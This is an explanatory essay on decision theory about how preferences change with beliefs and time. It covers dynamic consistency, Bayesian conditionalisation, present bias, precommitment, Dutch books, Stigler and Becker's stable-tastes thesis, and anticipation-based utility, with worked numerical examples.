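# Do preferences change as beliefs change, and does this make rational agents inconsistent over time?

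## Preferences, beliefs and consistency over time

Decision theory, economics and philosophy all study how an agent's preferences change over time, what changes them, and whether a rational agent's preferences would change at all. Very often, preferences change because the agent has learned something. A commuter plans to cycle to work, hears that heavy rain is coming, and now prefers to take the bus. Another commuter resolves every month to save part of her pay, but every payday she prefers to spend it. Both abandon an earlier intention, but decision theorists count only the second commuter as inconsistent. Explaining why requires a few formal concepts.

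### Wants and beliefs

A preference ranks one thing against another from some agent's point of view, as when someone prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a subjective comparative evaluation. Utility is a number that measures how strong such preferences are. If tea has utility 3, coffee 2 and water 0, the agent prefers coffee to water twice as strongly as they prefer tea to coffee. Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Most people's credence that a tossed coin will land heads is 0.5.

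An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in them. Consider a gardener who must decide whether to cover his seedlings tonight. If he leaves them uncovered, the outcome has utility 100 for him if they stay healthy and 0 if frost kills them. Covering them takes work but keeps them alive, and has utility 60 whatever the weather. His credence in frost is 0.3, so leaving them uncovered has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. This is higher than 60, so he prefers to leave them uncovered.

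The gardener's credence that the radio will broadcast a frost warning at six o'clock is 0.4, and his credence that there will be both a warning and a frost is 0.24. His credence in frost *given* a warning is therefore 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. Conditionalisation is the Bayesian rule that, after learning E, the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in it given E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the rule applies when learning means becoming certain of something that previously had a positive probability. So if the warning comes, the gardener's credence in frost rises to 0.6, the expected utility of leaving the seedlings uncovered drops to 40, and he prefers to cover them.

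### Derived and fundamental preferences

In one sense the gardener now wants something different, and in another he wants what he always wanted. Philosophers illustrate the difference with the example of a woman who can take either of two lottery tickets and doesn't care which. When she learns the winning number and sees it on one of the tickets, she wants that ticket very much, though her wish to win hasn't changed.

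Her preference for the left-hand ticket is derived, meaning that she holds it because she prefers winning to losing and believes this ticket will win. If she lost either that preference or that belief, she would no longer prefer the ticket. Her wish to win may in turn derive from a wish for money, and that from a wish for comfort or security, but the chain presumably stops somewhere. A preference that rests on no other preference is fundamental. In the gardener's case, the utilities 100, 60 and 0 stand in for the fundamental preferences, at least in this decision. The warning changes only the credences that weight these utilities.

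Much everyday change in preference is derived in this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste. By contrast, someone can grow tired of a brand of mustard without changing any belief about it.

Derived and fundamental preferences are not always easy to tell apart. What is derived for one person can be fundamental for another. One believer obeys God out of a wish to do good, while another wants to do good only because God commands it. A preference can also be both. A citizen might prefer democracy for its own sake and also because they believe it curbs corruption, in which case evidence against the belief would not remove the preference. Information can also change a preference without giving any reason for the change. For example, an outgoing person receives a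 letter with news of a death and loses all taste for company. The news caused the change, but the person may have no other wish that company now serves less well, so the change seems to be in a fundamental preference. Showing that someone's preference changed after they learned something is therefore not enough to show that the change was derived.

### Keeping to a plan

A plan here specifies what to do in each case that might arise. At noon, the gardener can compare the plans available to him. Leaving the seedlings uncovered whether or not there is a warning has an expected utility of 70, and covering them whether or not there is a warning has 60. Covering them only if there is a warning is better than either. Without a warning, his credence in frost would fall to 0.1 and leaving them uncovered would have an expected utility of 90, so the plan's expected utility is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 =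 78. His best plan therefore already includes the change of mind, and if he covers the seedlings after a warning, he is doing what he wanted at noon to do in that case.

This is dynamic consistency: whatever the agent learns, it still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred beforehand for that case. In symbols, let f and g be two plans and A an event the agent might learn has happened, with a credence above zero. Write f ≽ g for "the agent likes f at least as much as g" before learning anything, and f ≽_A g for the same comparison after learning A. Suppose f and g lead to the same outcomes whenever A does not happen. Dynamic consistency then requires:

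f ≽ g if and only if f ≽_A g.

For the gardener, A is the warning, f is "cover only if warned" and g is "never cover". The two plans differ only if there is a warning. He prefers f at noon (78 to 70) and still prefers it after the warning (60 to 40). Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes the requirement as a match between preferences over plans and preferences in the cases planned for, and argues that those have to be the cases the agent actually considers. On that reading, an agent who reacts to a possibility the plan didn't include has not broken the plan.

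Decision theorists usually pair this property with consequentialism, which has a different meaning here than in ethics. In the theory of dynamic choice, it is the rule that a choice depends only on what is still possible. If two plans f and f′ have the same outcomes whenever A happens, then an agent who has learned A is indifferent between them, written f ~_A f′. The gardener would violate the rule if, after the warning came, his decision about the covers depended on how good the seedlings would have looked after a night with no warning.

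Galanis notes that expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both properties, and Ghirardato (2002) formally proved the connection in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*. Hanany and Klibanoff see dynamic consistency as the main justification for Bayesian updating. It is less clear that a rational agent must have both properties.

### A reversal without news

The saver from the opening paragraph has a different problem. Suppose a bonus will reach her on day 30. She can spend it that day on a new phone, with a utility of 60 to her, or leave it alone until day 40 and spend it on a holiday with a utility of 100. Like most people she gives less weight to satisfactions that are further off. Suppose that a reward of utility u which is D days away has a present value of

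u / (1 + 0.1 × D).

As the days pass, the two rewards compare as follows.

| Day | Value of the phone | Value of the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 |

On day 0 she prefers the holiday and plans to wait for it. Five days before the bonus arrives, she values the two equally, and from then on she prefers the phone. This extra weight on near rewards is usually called present bias. The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days over one in 50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments on humans and other animals suggest that in plenty of cases preferences shift in this way from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one.

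The formal analysis goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time, knows everything relevant in advance, and may reconsider at any moment. Will this person follow the plan that looked best at the start, if all his expectations about his future desires and means turn out to be right? In general he won't. At date τ he assigns a plan the value

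Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it yields at that moment, and λ is a discount function of the distance between t and the present. It matters that λ depends on distance rather than on the calendar. A man may care more about champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches. If he cares more about it only because it is getting close, the weight keeps shifting.

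The best plan spreads consumption so that a little more would be worth the same, after discounting, at every date. Someone who recalculates later applies the same rule with the discount function shifted to start at the new date. The two plans agree at every later date only if the function shrinks by the same proportion in every interval of a given length, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Economists call this exponential discounting. Under it, the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so someone who planned in 1956 how to split spending between those two years has no reason to change the plan in 1957.

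Impatience alone therefore does not make an agent inconsistent. If the saver discounted by a steady 5 per cent a day, she would prefer the holiday to the phone on day 0 (14.2 to 13.9) and still prefer it on day 30 (61.4 to 60). At 6 per cent she would be more impatient but still consistent, because she would prefer the phone throughout and never plan to wait.

In another version of the story, her boiler fails on day 29 and she spends the bonus on a new one the next day. Someone who saw only her bank statements could not tell this from buying the phone, since in both cases she meant to save and then spent. The cases differ in what she wanted on day 0. If asked then, she would have said she wanted to replace the boiler if it broke, and she did. She would also have said she wanted to wait for the holiday if nothing unexpected happened, but in the original story nothing unexpected happened and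 she bought the phone anyway. Strotz deliberately left risk and uncertainty out of his model, so the people in it drop their plans without receiving any news.

The test is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because people rarely work out in advance what they would want in every contingency, and someone who has just given in to temptation can usually cite some new information as the reason.

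### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Agents prone to such reversals can deal with them in different ways. Suppose that on day 0 a bank offers to lock away the saver's bonus until day 40. The fee would leave her with a slightly cheaper holiday, with a utility of 90. On day 0 she values that holiday at 90 / 5 = 18.

A naive agent does not foresee that her preference will change. She expects to wait for the full holiday, which is worth 20 to her on day 0, so she sees no reason to pay the fee. On day 30 she buys the phone, an outcome she had valued at only 15. Strotz calls such a person a "spendthrift".

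A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it. She knows that she will spend the money if it is free on day 30, so she rules out the full holiday. That leaves the phone at 15 and the locked account at 18, and she chooses the locked account. Strotz called this precommitment. He saw it in Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and in his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. Where no lock is available, he advised choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. He also explained that people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. The saver, for example, might need the locked money to replace a boiler.

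A resolute agent keeps to her original plan even though her preference changes. She refuses the lock and waits on day 30, although the phone is then worth 60 to her and the holiday 50. She does best of all when judged by her day 0 preferences, with the full 20.

The standard literary example of sophisticated choice is Ulysses, who would most like to hear the Sirens unbound and then sail home. He predicts that their song will make him want to stay, so he has himself tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors sophisticated choice in general and doubts whether resolute choice makes sense, because if someone prefers the phone on day 30, all things considered, it is hard to see what choosing the holiday could mean. If she values sticking to her resolutions, that value belongs in the utilities, and she doesn't prefer the phone after all.

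Defenders of resoluteness reply that rationality should not be judged one act at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating best serves its concerns, and that this will sometimes mean carrying out a plan against a present preference. Michael Bratman, who also works on planning, gives weight to how the agent will look back on the choice, and a saver who keeps giving in can expect to regret it. The doubt about what resolute choice means is serious, but much of the position's appeal is that the resolute saver needs no fee or lock.

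### Four views

Views differ on whether an ideally rational agent's preferences would change and whether it would keep to its plans. One view is that its fundamental preferences stay fixed and new information changes only the preferences derived from them. Such an agent keeps to its plans by conditionalising and maximising expected utility. A rival view is that beliefs are part of what people value, so utility depends on what someone believes or expects as well as on what happens. This seems to be true of a patient who would rather not hear a diagnosis. A third view is that learning can change basic values themselves, not just the choice of means to them. A fourth is that a rational agent may depart from its plans, because some reasonable attitudes to uncertainty, such as preferring bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, are hard to combine with both dynamic consistency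 and consequentialism.

These views differ on whether anything stays fixed while preferences change, whether a belief can be good or bad to hold apart from its usefulness, and whether abandoning a plan is always a failure of reason. Some of this can be studied experimentally, and *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) tests the two properties in its title. The answers also bear on whether an advanced AI would keep its goals as it learns, whether someone could steer an agent by controlling what it believes, and which of a person's preferences an AI should serve if it can change them.

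## The view that only beliefs change

The first of the four views is the standard one in decision theory and economics. Dietrich and List (2011) reject it in *A model of non-informational preference change*. They describe it as the view that fundamental preferences are fixed and that every change of preference between the available options comes from Bayesian learning. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in 1739 that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief.

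If the standard view is right, then a rational agent can change its mind every day without ever being inconsistent. The proof is short.

### Why the best plan includes the change of mind

A teacher is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Before she hears a forecast, her credence in rain is 0.3. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, because it is a nuisance but keeps her dry. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she prefers to leave it.

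The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. Her credence that it will predict rain is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and her credence in rain given that prediction is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If the forecast predicts rain, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella falls to about 3.7 and she prefers to carry it. If it predicts dry weather, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is about 9.

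She has four possible plans. Each plan's expected utility is the sum of a contribution from the bad-forecast case and one from the good-forecast case.

| Plan | From bad forecasts | From good forecasts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave it | 1.40 | 5.60 | 7.00 |
| Always carry it | 2.28 | 3.72 | 6.00 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is bad | 2.28 | 5.60 | 7.88 |
| Carry it only if the forecast is good | 1.40 | 3.72 | 5.12 |

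She gets the best plan by choosing the larger number in each of the two middle columns. Under that plan, she carries the umbrella after a bad forecast, which is also what she will want to do when she hears one. As with the gardener, her best plan already includes the change of mind.

This works for any number of acts and any number of possible pieces of news. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the pieces of news the agent might receive, exactly one of which will arrive. A plan f picks an act f(Eᵢ) for each of them. Write p for the agent's present credences and u(a, s) for the utility of act a when the world is in state s. The expected utility of the plan is

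EU(f) = Σᵢ Σₛ p(s and Eᵢ) × u(f(Eᵢ), s).

Since p(s and Eᵢ) equals p(Eᵢ) × p(s | Eᵢ), this is the same as

EU(f) = Σᵢ p(Eᵢ) × [ Σₛ p(s | Eᵢ) × u(f(Eᵢ), s) ].

The expression in square brackets is the expected utility of the act f(Eᵢ), calculated with the agent's credences given Eᵢ. The act planned for one piece of news appears in only one bracket, so the agent can choose each act separately without affecting the rest of the sum. The best plan therefore assigns to each Eᵢ the act that makes its bracket largest. After learning Eᵢ, an agent that conditionalises has the credences p(s | Eᵢ) and unchanged utilities, so it compares the acts using the same bracket and prefers the act that the plan assigned to Eᵢ.

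The derivation works only if the utilities stay the same. If u changed when the news arrived, the agent would be maximising a different bracketed expression and might well prefer a different act. This happened to the saver who spent her bonus, although the passage of time, rather than news, changed her comparison. The derivation also assumes that the agent can list the possible news in advance, and that hearing the news affects the outcomes only through the act it leads to.

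### Free information

The same sum shows that information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who conditionalises, provided that obtaining it has no disadvantages of its own. This result is known as Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. Without a forecast, the teacher has to do the same thing in every case. With one, she can still follow the plan "always leave it" or "always carry it", but she can also choose according to what she hears. Her best plan with a forecast is therefore at least as good as her best plan without one.

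The forecast is worth 7.88 − 7 = 0.88 to her. A perfect forecast would be worth 1.8, since she would carry the umbrella on every wet day and no dry ones. A forecast that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because she would leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast was. Even after a forecast of rain, her credence in rain would be about 0.39, and leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 6.09, still above the 6 from carrying it.

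The theorem fails for people who update in other ways. Suppose the teacher overreacts to the weak forecast and carries the umbrella whenever it predicts rain. By her credences before the forecast, that policy has an expected utility of 6.96, so she would do slightly better not to listen. The theorem also fails if knowing something can be unpleasant in itself, and the view that beliefs are part of what people value starts from this possibility.

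### Bets against other ways of updating

So far, conditionalising is enough for dynamic consistency. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, argued that it is also necessary under certain assumptions. They assume, among other things, consequentialism and that the agent's choices before any news arrives are based on beliefs. Roughly, the second assumption means that if someone would rather win a prize if it rains than if it snows, this is because she thinks rain more likely, and she would choose the same way if the prize were larger. If an agent that meets these assumptions is dynamically consistent whatever it learns, then its beliefs must behave like probabilities and it must update them by conditionalising. This result is more general than the umbrella calculation because it does not assume from the start that the agent maximises expected utility.

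A more concrete argument uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which the agent is willing to accept, that together guarantee the agent a loss. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers agents who accept any bet whose expected payoff in money is zero or more, and who give positive credence to every possible sequence of observations. Weinstein proves that, for such agents, updating by Bayes' rule, being dynamically consistent, and being immune to Dutch books are equivalent. Other researchers had proved versions of this earlier, but Weinstein's proof has the advantage of showing how to construct the bets.

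Suppose the teacher underreacts to forecasts. After a bad one, her credence in rain rises only to 0.5, when conditionalising would take it to 0.63. A bookmaker who knows this offers her two bets before the forecast. In the main bet, she wins $7 if the forecast is bad and it rains, and loses $12 if the forecast is bad and it stays dry. Her expected payoff is 0.24 × 7 − 0.14 × 12 = 0, so she accepts. In a small side bet, she wins $1 if the forecast is bad and it stays dry, and loses 14 cents otherwise. Her expected payoff is about 2 cents, so she accepts again. Then, if the forecast is bad, he offers her a third bet in which she loses $7 if it rains and wins $7 if it doesn't. Her credence in rain is now 0.5, so she thinks this bet is fair.

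| What happens | Main bet | Side bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast, rain | +$7 | −$0.14 | −$7 | −$0.14 |
| Bad forecast, dry | −$12 | +$1 | +$7 | −$4 |
| Good forecast | $0 | −$0.14 | not offered | −$0.14 |

She loses money whatever happens. If she had conditionalised, she would have refused the third bet, because its expected payoff is about −$1.84 at a credence of 0.63 in rain.

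The guaranteed loss is mainly a sign that her preferences depart from her own plan. Suppose that before the forecast the bookmaker had asked whether she wanted the third bet to take effect if the forecast was bad. She would have said no, since by her credences at that time it had an expected payoff of −70 cents. After the bad forecast she says yes, contrary to her plan for that exact case. Her preferences would conflict with that plan even if she refused to gamble or, like most people, never met a bookmaker who knew how she would update.

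Weinstein is more interested in a different difficulty, which arises when someone sees a pattern he had given no credence to. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair and follows Bayes' rule must still believe that the next toss is 50–50 after seeing a hundred heads in a row. He could have avoided this by starting with some credence that the coin was biased. But if the coin then alternates perfectly between heads and tails, his credences will converge on its being an ordinary fair coin, even though anyone watching would have spotted the pattern. To be safe, he would need to give some credence to every possible pattern before the first toss, and Weinstein points out that no one can compute such a set of beliefs.

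A sensible person would throw out the old model and adopt a new one, although this violates Bayes' rule. Weinstein shows that this does limited damage if it is rare. The loss that a bookmaker can guarantee is at most the person's initial credence that he will ever replace his model, multiplied by the most he has at stake. If that credence is 0.01 and he never stakes more than $100, the guaranteed loss is at most $1. This seems to be a good reply to the complaint that only an impossibly far-sighted agent could be consistent, because a less far-sighted agent can come close.

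### Addiction and fashion

The discussion so far has assumed fixed utilities. The best-known argument that economists should treat people's tastes as fixed is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes", which people usually take to mean that an argument is over once it comes down to what each side likes. Stigler and Becker suggest instead that there is nothing to dispute because tastes are as stable as the Rocky Mountains and much the same for everyone. The standard view does not need the claim that everyone's tastes are similar.

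Stigler and Becker accept that no one can prove directly that tastes are stable. They recommend the assumption as a method, and they test it on behavior that seems to show tastes changing. Their main idea is that people use the goods they buy, together with their time and skills, to produce the things they want for their own sake, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A commodity has no market price, but it has a cost to the person who produces it, and this cost can change even when shop prices do not.

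Some people listen to more and more classical music as they get older. The economist Alfred Marshall thought that their taste for it was getting stronger. According to Stigler and Becker, these listeners want appreciation of music, and want it exactly as much as they always did. Listening has trained their ears, so they now get more appreciation out of an hour. Because the same amount of appreciation takes less time, they consume more of it.

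Heroin has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and every dose makes future euphoria more expensive. Suppose that one dose gives a new user 10 units of euphoria and an experienced user only 5. If the experienced user settled for 4 units, he would take 0.8 of a dose, and his use would fall. But if his demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its cost, he may cut back only to 8 units, which takes 1.6 doses. He then uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, though his tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker conclude that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria is insensitive to price, whereas most people would say that addiction causes the insensitivity.

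The model therefore predicts that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce its use only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce its use a lot. It also implies that a user who correctly foresaw the effects of his addiction and still chose to start is better off, by his own standards, than if someone had stopped him. His rising consumption was part of his plan from the beginning, just as carrying the umbrella was part of the teacher's. This may be true of some users, but many addicts try to quit and fail. Some also pay to put the drug out of their own reach, much as the sophisticated saver paid the bank to lock away her bonus, although an agent with fixed tastes who foresaw everything would have no reason to do so.

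Fashion looks like an even harder case, because people who wanted jackets with padded shoulders in the 1980s later stopped wanting them, although the jackets hadn't changed. Stigler and Becker answer that fashionable people want social distinction, which they get by being early to adopt what others will soon approve of. A jacket stops providing distinction once everyone has one. This would explain why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, which nobody sees, and why furniture goes in and out of fashion more than houses, which are expensive to replace. It would also explain why people feel forced to keep up, since when some people gain distinction, others lose it and have to spend more to get it back.

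Only some of these explanations are about beliefs. Advertising is the clearest example of one that is, since in Stigler and Becker's model it changes what consumers believe, correctly or not, a product will do for them. The music lover has instead acquired a skill, and the heroin user has developed a tolerance. These are changes in their circumstances, though their beliefs may change to match.

Stigler and Becker even reject discounting of the future. They count it as a change of taste when someone's desire for consumption in 1984 grows as 1984 approaches, and they say that applying their assumption of fixed tastes consistently sets the discount rate at zero. Strotz showed that a person who discounts at a steady rate will keep to his plans, so fixed tastes in Stigler and Becker's sense are a stronger condition than dynamic consistency.

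### Two models of belief change

Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares three models, each of which allows more to change than the one before. In the first, classical conditioning, only the agent's information changes. Its fundamental desires stay the same, and so do its fundamental beliefs, which include beliefs about what each piece of evidence would show. The teacher fits this model because she already had a credence of 0.63 in rain given a bad forecast, and she then learned only that the forecast was bad.

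Often, though, people don't become certain of anything. Suppose the teacher hears the forecast on a crackling radio and is only 70 per cent sure that it predicted rain. The second model uses a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for cases like this. If the experience changes her credences in the possibilities A₁, …, Aₙ from p(Aᵢ) to q(Aᵢ), her new credence in any claim X should be

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ).

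Her new credence in rain is 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.47. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of about 5.3, so she takes it. She would take it as long as she was at least 57 per cent sure she had heard a bad forecast. If she were completely sure, Jeffrey's rule would give the same answer as conditionalisation.

Bradley's second model also covers changes in an agent's prior beliefs. The teacher might reconsider how often it rains in November and raise her credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.45 without learning anything new. She would then prefer to carry the umbrella, by 6 to 5.5, though her utilities would be unchanged. The third model departs from the standard view by letting fundamental desires change too.

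The second model can explain more changes of preference than the first, but it does not guarantee consistency. The proof above dealt with news that the agent could plan for, and a change of heart about November is not obviously news of that kind. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the teacher's credence in rain will rise from 0.3 to 0.45 by tomorrow whatever happens. Today she is willing to sell him, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Tomorrow she is willing to buy it back for 45 cents. If he makes both trades, she loses 15 cents whether or not it rains, although her values never changed. So an agent with fixed values is consistent only if her credences also change in the right way.

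In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) had already treated changing one's preferences as partly a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical output of fixed desires and new information.

### Are the assumptions ad hoc?

With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change of belief. Dietrich and List (2012) set out the general method in *Where do preferences come from?* One first divides the options more finely, so that "a padded jacket" becomes two possible outcomes, a padded jacket that people admire and one that people laugh at. One then assumes that the buyer has always preferred the first to a plain jacket and a plain jacket to the second. On this account, she stops buying padded jackets because she now thinks that people would laugh.

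Dietrich and List think that this works for some changes but not in general. First, the buyer must have given some credence to both outcomes from the start, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a credence from zero. In 1985 she may never have imagined that anyone would laugh. Second, if every change of preference were a response to information, people would always be dynamically consistent. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine would tempt him once he was inside, not because he expects to learn anything about wine. Third, the approach attributes to people beliefs and preferences about a huge number of finely divided outcomes, so it keeps the theory of tastes simple only by making the theory of the mind much more complicated.

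Bradley makes the related objection that the changes in belief Stigler and Becker need in order to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they want to avoid, and no better constrained by the evidence.

Stigler and Becker had made the opposite accusation, that economists who appeal to a change of taste are usually covering up a failure to explain something, since a change of taste can account for any behavior. Explanations based on costs and incomes are less flexible. If something becomes more expensive, people should generally buy less of it, so an explanation that implies otherwise is doubtful.

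Both sides have a point, and which explanation is ad hoc seems to depend on the case. The assumption that fashionable people want distinction is justified because it also explains why fashions are concentrated in visible and short-lived goods. The assumption about euphoria is partly justified too, since it predicts how users will respond to prices. But heroin acts directly on the brain, and it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. A change of taste has a known cause in this case, so using it as an explanation is not an evasion.

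*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi 2021) makes the problem for the standard view more precise with a theorem about belief. Suppose an observer sees people's beliefs before and after they receive some information, but doesn't know how they expected to interpret it. If there are finitely many possibilities and people initially give each of them some credence, then any pattern of later beliefs is compatible with Bayes' rule. For example, suppose everyone in a town raises their credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.9 overnight. They could be following Bayes' rule, even though they seem to have overreacted. Perhaps they all saw a kind of cloud that they had expected to see with probability 0.2, and would otherwise have lowered their credence to 0.15. Their initial credence would then equal the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, because 0.2 × 0.9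 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. The observer can rule this out only by making a further assumption, such as that people know how often such clouds appear.

Defenders of the standard view can nearly always find beliefs that would account for an apparent change in tastes, which helps their case in one way. But if suitable beliefs can reconcile fixed tastes with any behavior, then citing those beliefs explains little, and the behavior does not support the claim that tastes are fixed. In their better examples, Stigler and Becker avoid this problem by specifying the hidden factor in advance and saying what else should follow from it.

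Defenders can also restrict the view to ideally rational agents. They might say that the man outside the bar and the saver are not ideally rational, so neither is a counterexample. That is a fair reply to the evidence about humans, but the umbrella argument does not establish the view even for ideal agents. It shows that an agent will keep to its plans if its utilities stay fixed and it conditionalises. It assumes the fixed utilities and gives no reason to think that rationality requires them.

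A reason might come from the agent's own point of view. The teacher's plan is best by her current utilities, and if those had changed by the time she heard the forecast, she might not carry it out. If she foresees this, she has some reason to prevent it. But that is a reason for her to want her utilities to stay the same, and she may not be able to control whether they do.

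## The view that beliefs are part of what people value

Someone who has booked a holiday for August may start enjoying it in June because he believes he is going. The umbrella calculation assigned a utility to each combination of act and weather, but none to how the teacher felt while she waited. On the second of the four views, this leaves out part of what people value. Hope, dread and disappointment depend on what a person expects, so a theory that includes them needs belief-dependent utility.

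An agent whose utilities depend partly on its own beliefs can fail to keep to its plans even if its fundamental preferences never change and it updates its credences perfectly.

### Hope and dread

People often put off pleasant things and hurry unpleasant ones. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), the economist George Loewenstein gives the examples of postponing a vacation, bringing forward a dental appointment and saving an expensive bottle of champagne for a long time. Someone who only discounted the future would do the opposite. Loewenstein suggests that Strotz might have built an equally strong critique of the usual theory of discounting if he had started from behavior like this.

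Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, turned the idea into a general theory. Outcomes in ordinary decision theory are usually physical things such as money or health. Caplin and Leahy's outcomes also include the agent's state of mind before the uncertainty is resolved, which depends on the agent's credences at that time. The agent then maximises expected utility over these larger outcomes. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, describe a version for anxiety. Leaving out a term for pleasant anticipation, it amounts to

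U = v(x) − θ × Var(x),

where v(x) is the utility of the eventual payoff x, Var(x) is the variance of x according to the agent's credences while waiting, and θ measures how much uncertainty bothers the agent.

Suppose a pianist has a recital in a month and can wait until that night to choose the last piece. An easy piece is worth 10 to her. A difficult one is worth 16 if it goes well and 8 if it goes badly. She considers these equally likely, so the average is 12 and the variance is 16. If θ is 0.2, a month of anxiety about playing the difficult piece lowers its value to her by 3.2, to 8.8. At the start of the month, she therefore prefers to play the easy piece. But on the night, the month of waiting is over, so she compares 12 with 10 and plays the difficult one. If she foresees this, she will be anxious all month, and she would do better to commit to the easy piece by having it printed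 in the program.

She has learned nothing new during the month. Her ranking of the two pieces changes because one drawback of the difficult piece is a feeling she has before the recital, and that feeling is in the past by the time she chooses. Caplin and Leahy's own example is about investment. People may accept a lower return on safe assets because owning them causes less anxiety. This might help explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets.

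### Personal equilibrium

Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, shows that an agent can be inconsistent over time even if its utility function is the same in every period and its expectations are correct. This kind of inconsistency therefore doesn't depend on changing utilities. One could argue that the pianist's utilities do change, because she counts the anxiety at the start of the month and ignores it on the night, which would make her similar to the present-biased saver.

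Kőszegi's model has two periods. In the first, the agent may make a choice that affects what she can do later. She then forms an expectation f, a probability distribution over what will happen in the second period. The expectation may please or frighten her, and she cannot undo its effect afterwards. In the second period she chooses among the options she has left. Her utility in either period can depend on all of this, including her earlier expectation. Economists call the agent self 1 in the first period and self 2 in the second.

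What she expects depends on what she will do, and what she will want to do may depend on what she expected, so her expectations and choices have to be worked out together. A personal equilibrium is a combination of the two that meets the following conditions.

1. Self 2 chooses the option with the highest expected utility, taking f as given because it is past.
2. The expectation f is correct, so it matches what self 2 will actually do.
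3. Self 1 makes the best choice available to her, knowing which expectation and which later behavior each option would lead to.

Neither self chooses f directly. Self 1 cannot decide to expect something that she knows she won't do.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a woman plans in the fall to train for a marathon all winter. Let f be her credence in the fall that she will keep to the plan, and let k be 1 if she keeps to it and 0 if she quits. In both periods her utility is

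U = 4f − k.

She enjoys the prospect of becoming a marathon runner, and this enjoyment is worth up to 4. The training is unpleasant and is worth −1.

| | She keeps to the plan | She quits |
|---|---|---|
| She expected to keep to it (f = 1) | 3 | 4 |
| She expected to quit (f = 0) | −1 | 0 |

The best outcome she could correctly expect is to keep to the plan, with a utility of 3. But once winter comes she has already had the enjoyment, and quitting would raise her utility to 4. Quitting is better whatever she expected, since 4f is always more than 4f − 1, so she quits. She foresees this in the fall, so in the only personal equilibrium f = 0, she has nothing to look forward to, and U = 0.

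Kőszegi's own example has the same structure. A restaurant-goer gets a utility of 2 from expecting a light meal and eating one, and 1 from expecting a rich meal and eating one. She would get the most utility from expecting a light meal and then surprising herself with a rich one, but she knows herself too well to be surprised. She therefore expects the rich meal, eats it and gets a utility of 1.

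The runner is dynamically inconsistent, since her preferred plan was to keep training and she later prefers to quit. The saver was inconsistent because the relative weight she gave to the phone and the holiday shifted as the days passed, but the runner's weights do not shift. In winter she still values her earlier enjoyment at 4, but she can no longer affect it.

She can fix the problem by giving a friend something worth 2 to her, which the friend will keep if she quits. Quitting would then be worse for her than training. She would expect to keep training, do so, and get her deposit back, for a utility of 3. A naive runner does even better, with a utility of 4, because she wrongly expects to keep training, enjoys the prospect all fall, and then quits. The naive saver did worst of all by her original preferences, but the naive runner benefits from her mistaken belief because the belief itself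 gives her pleasure.

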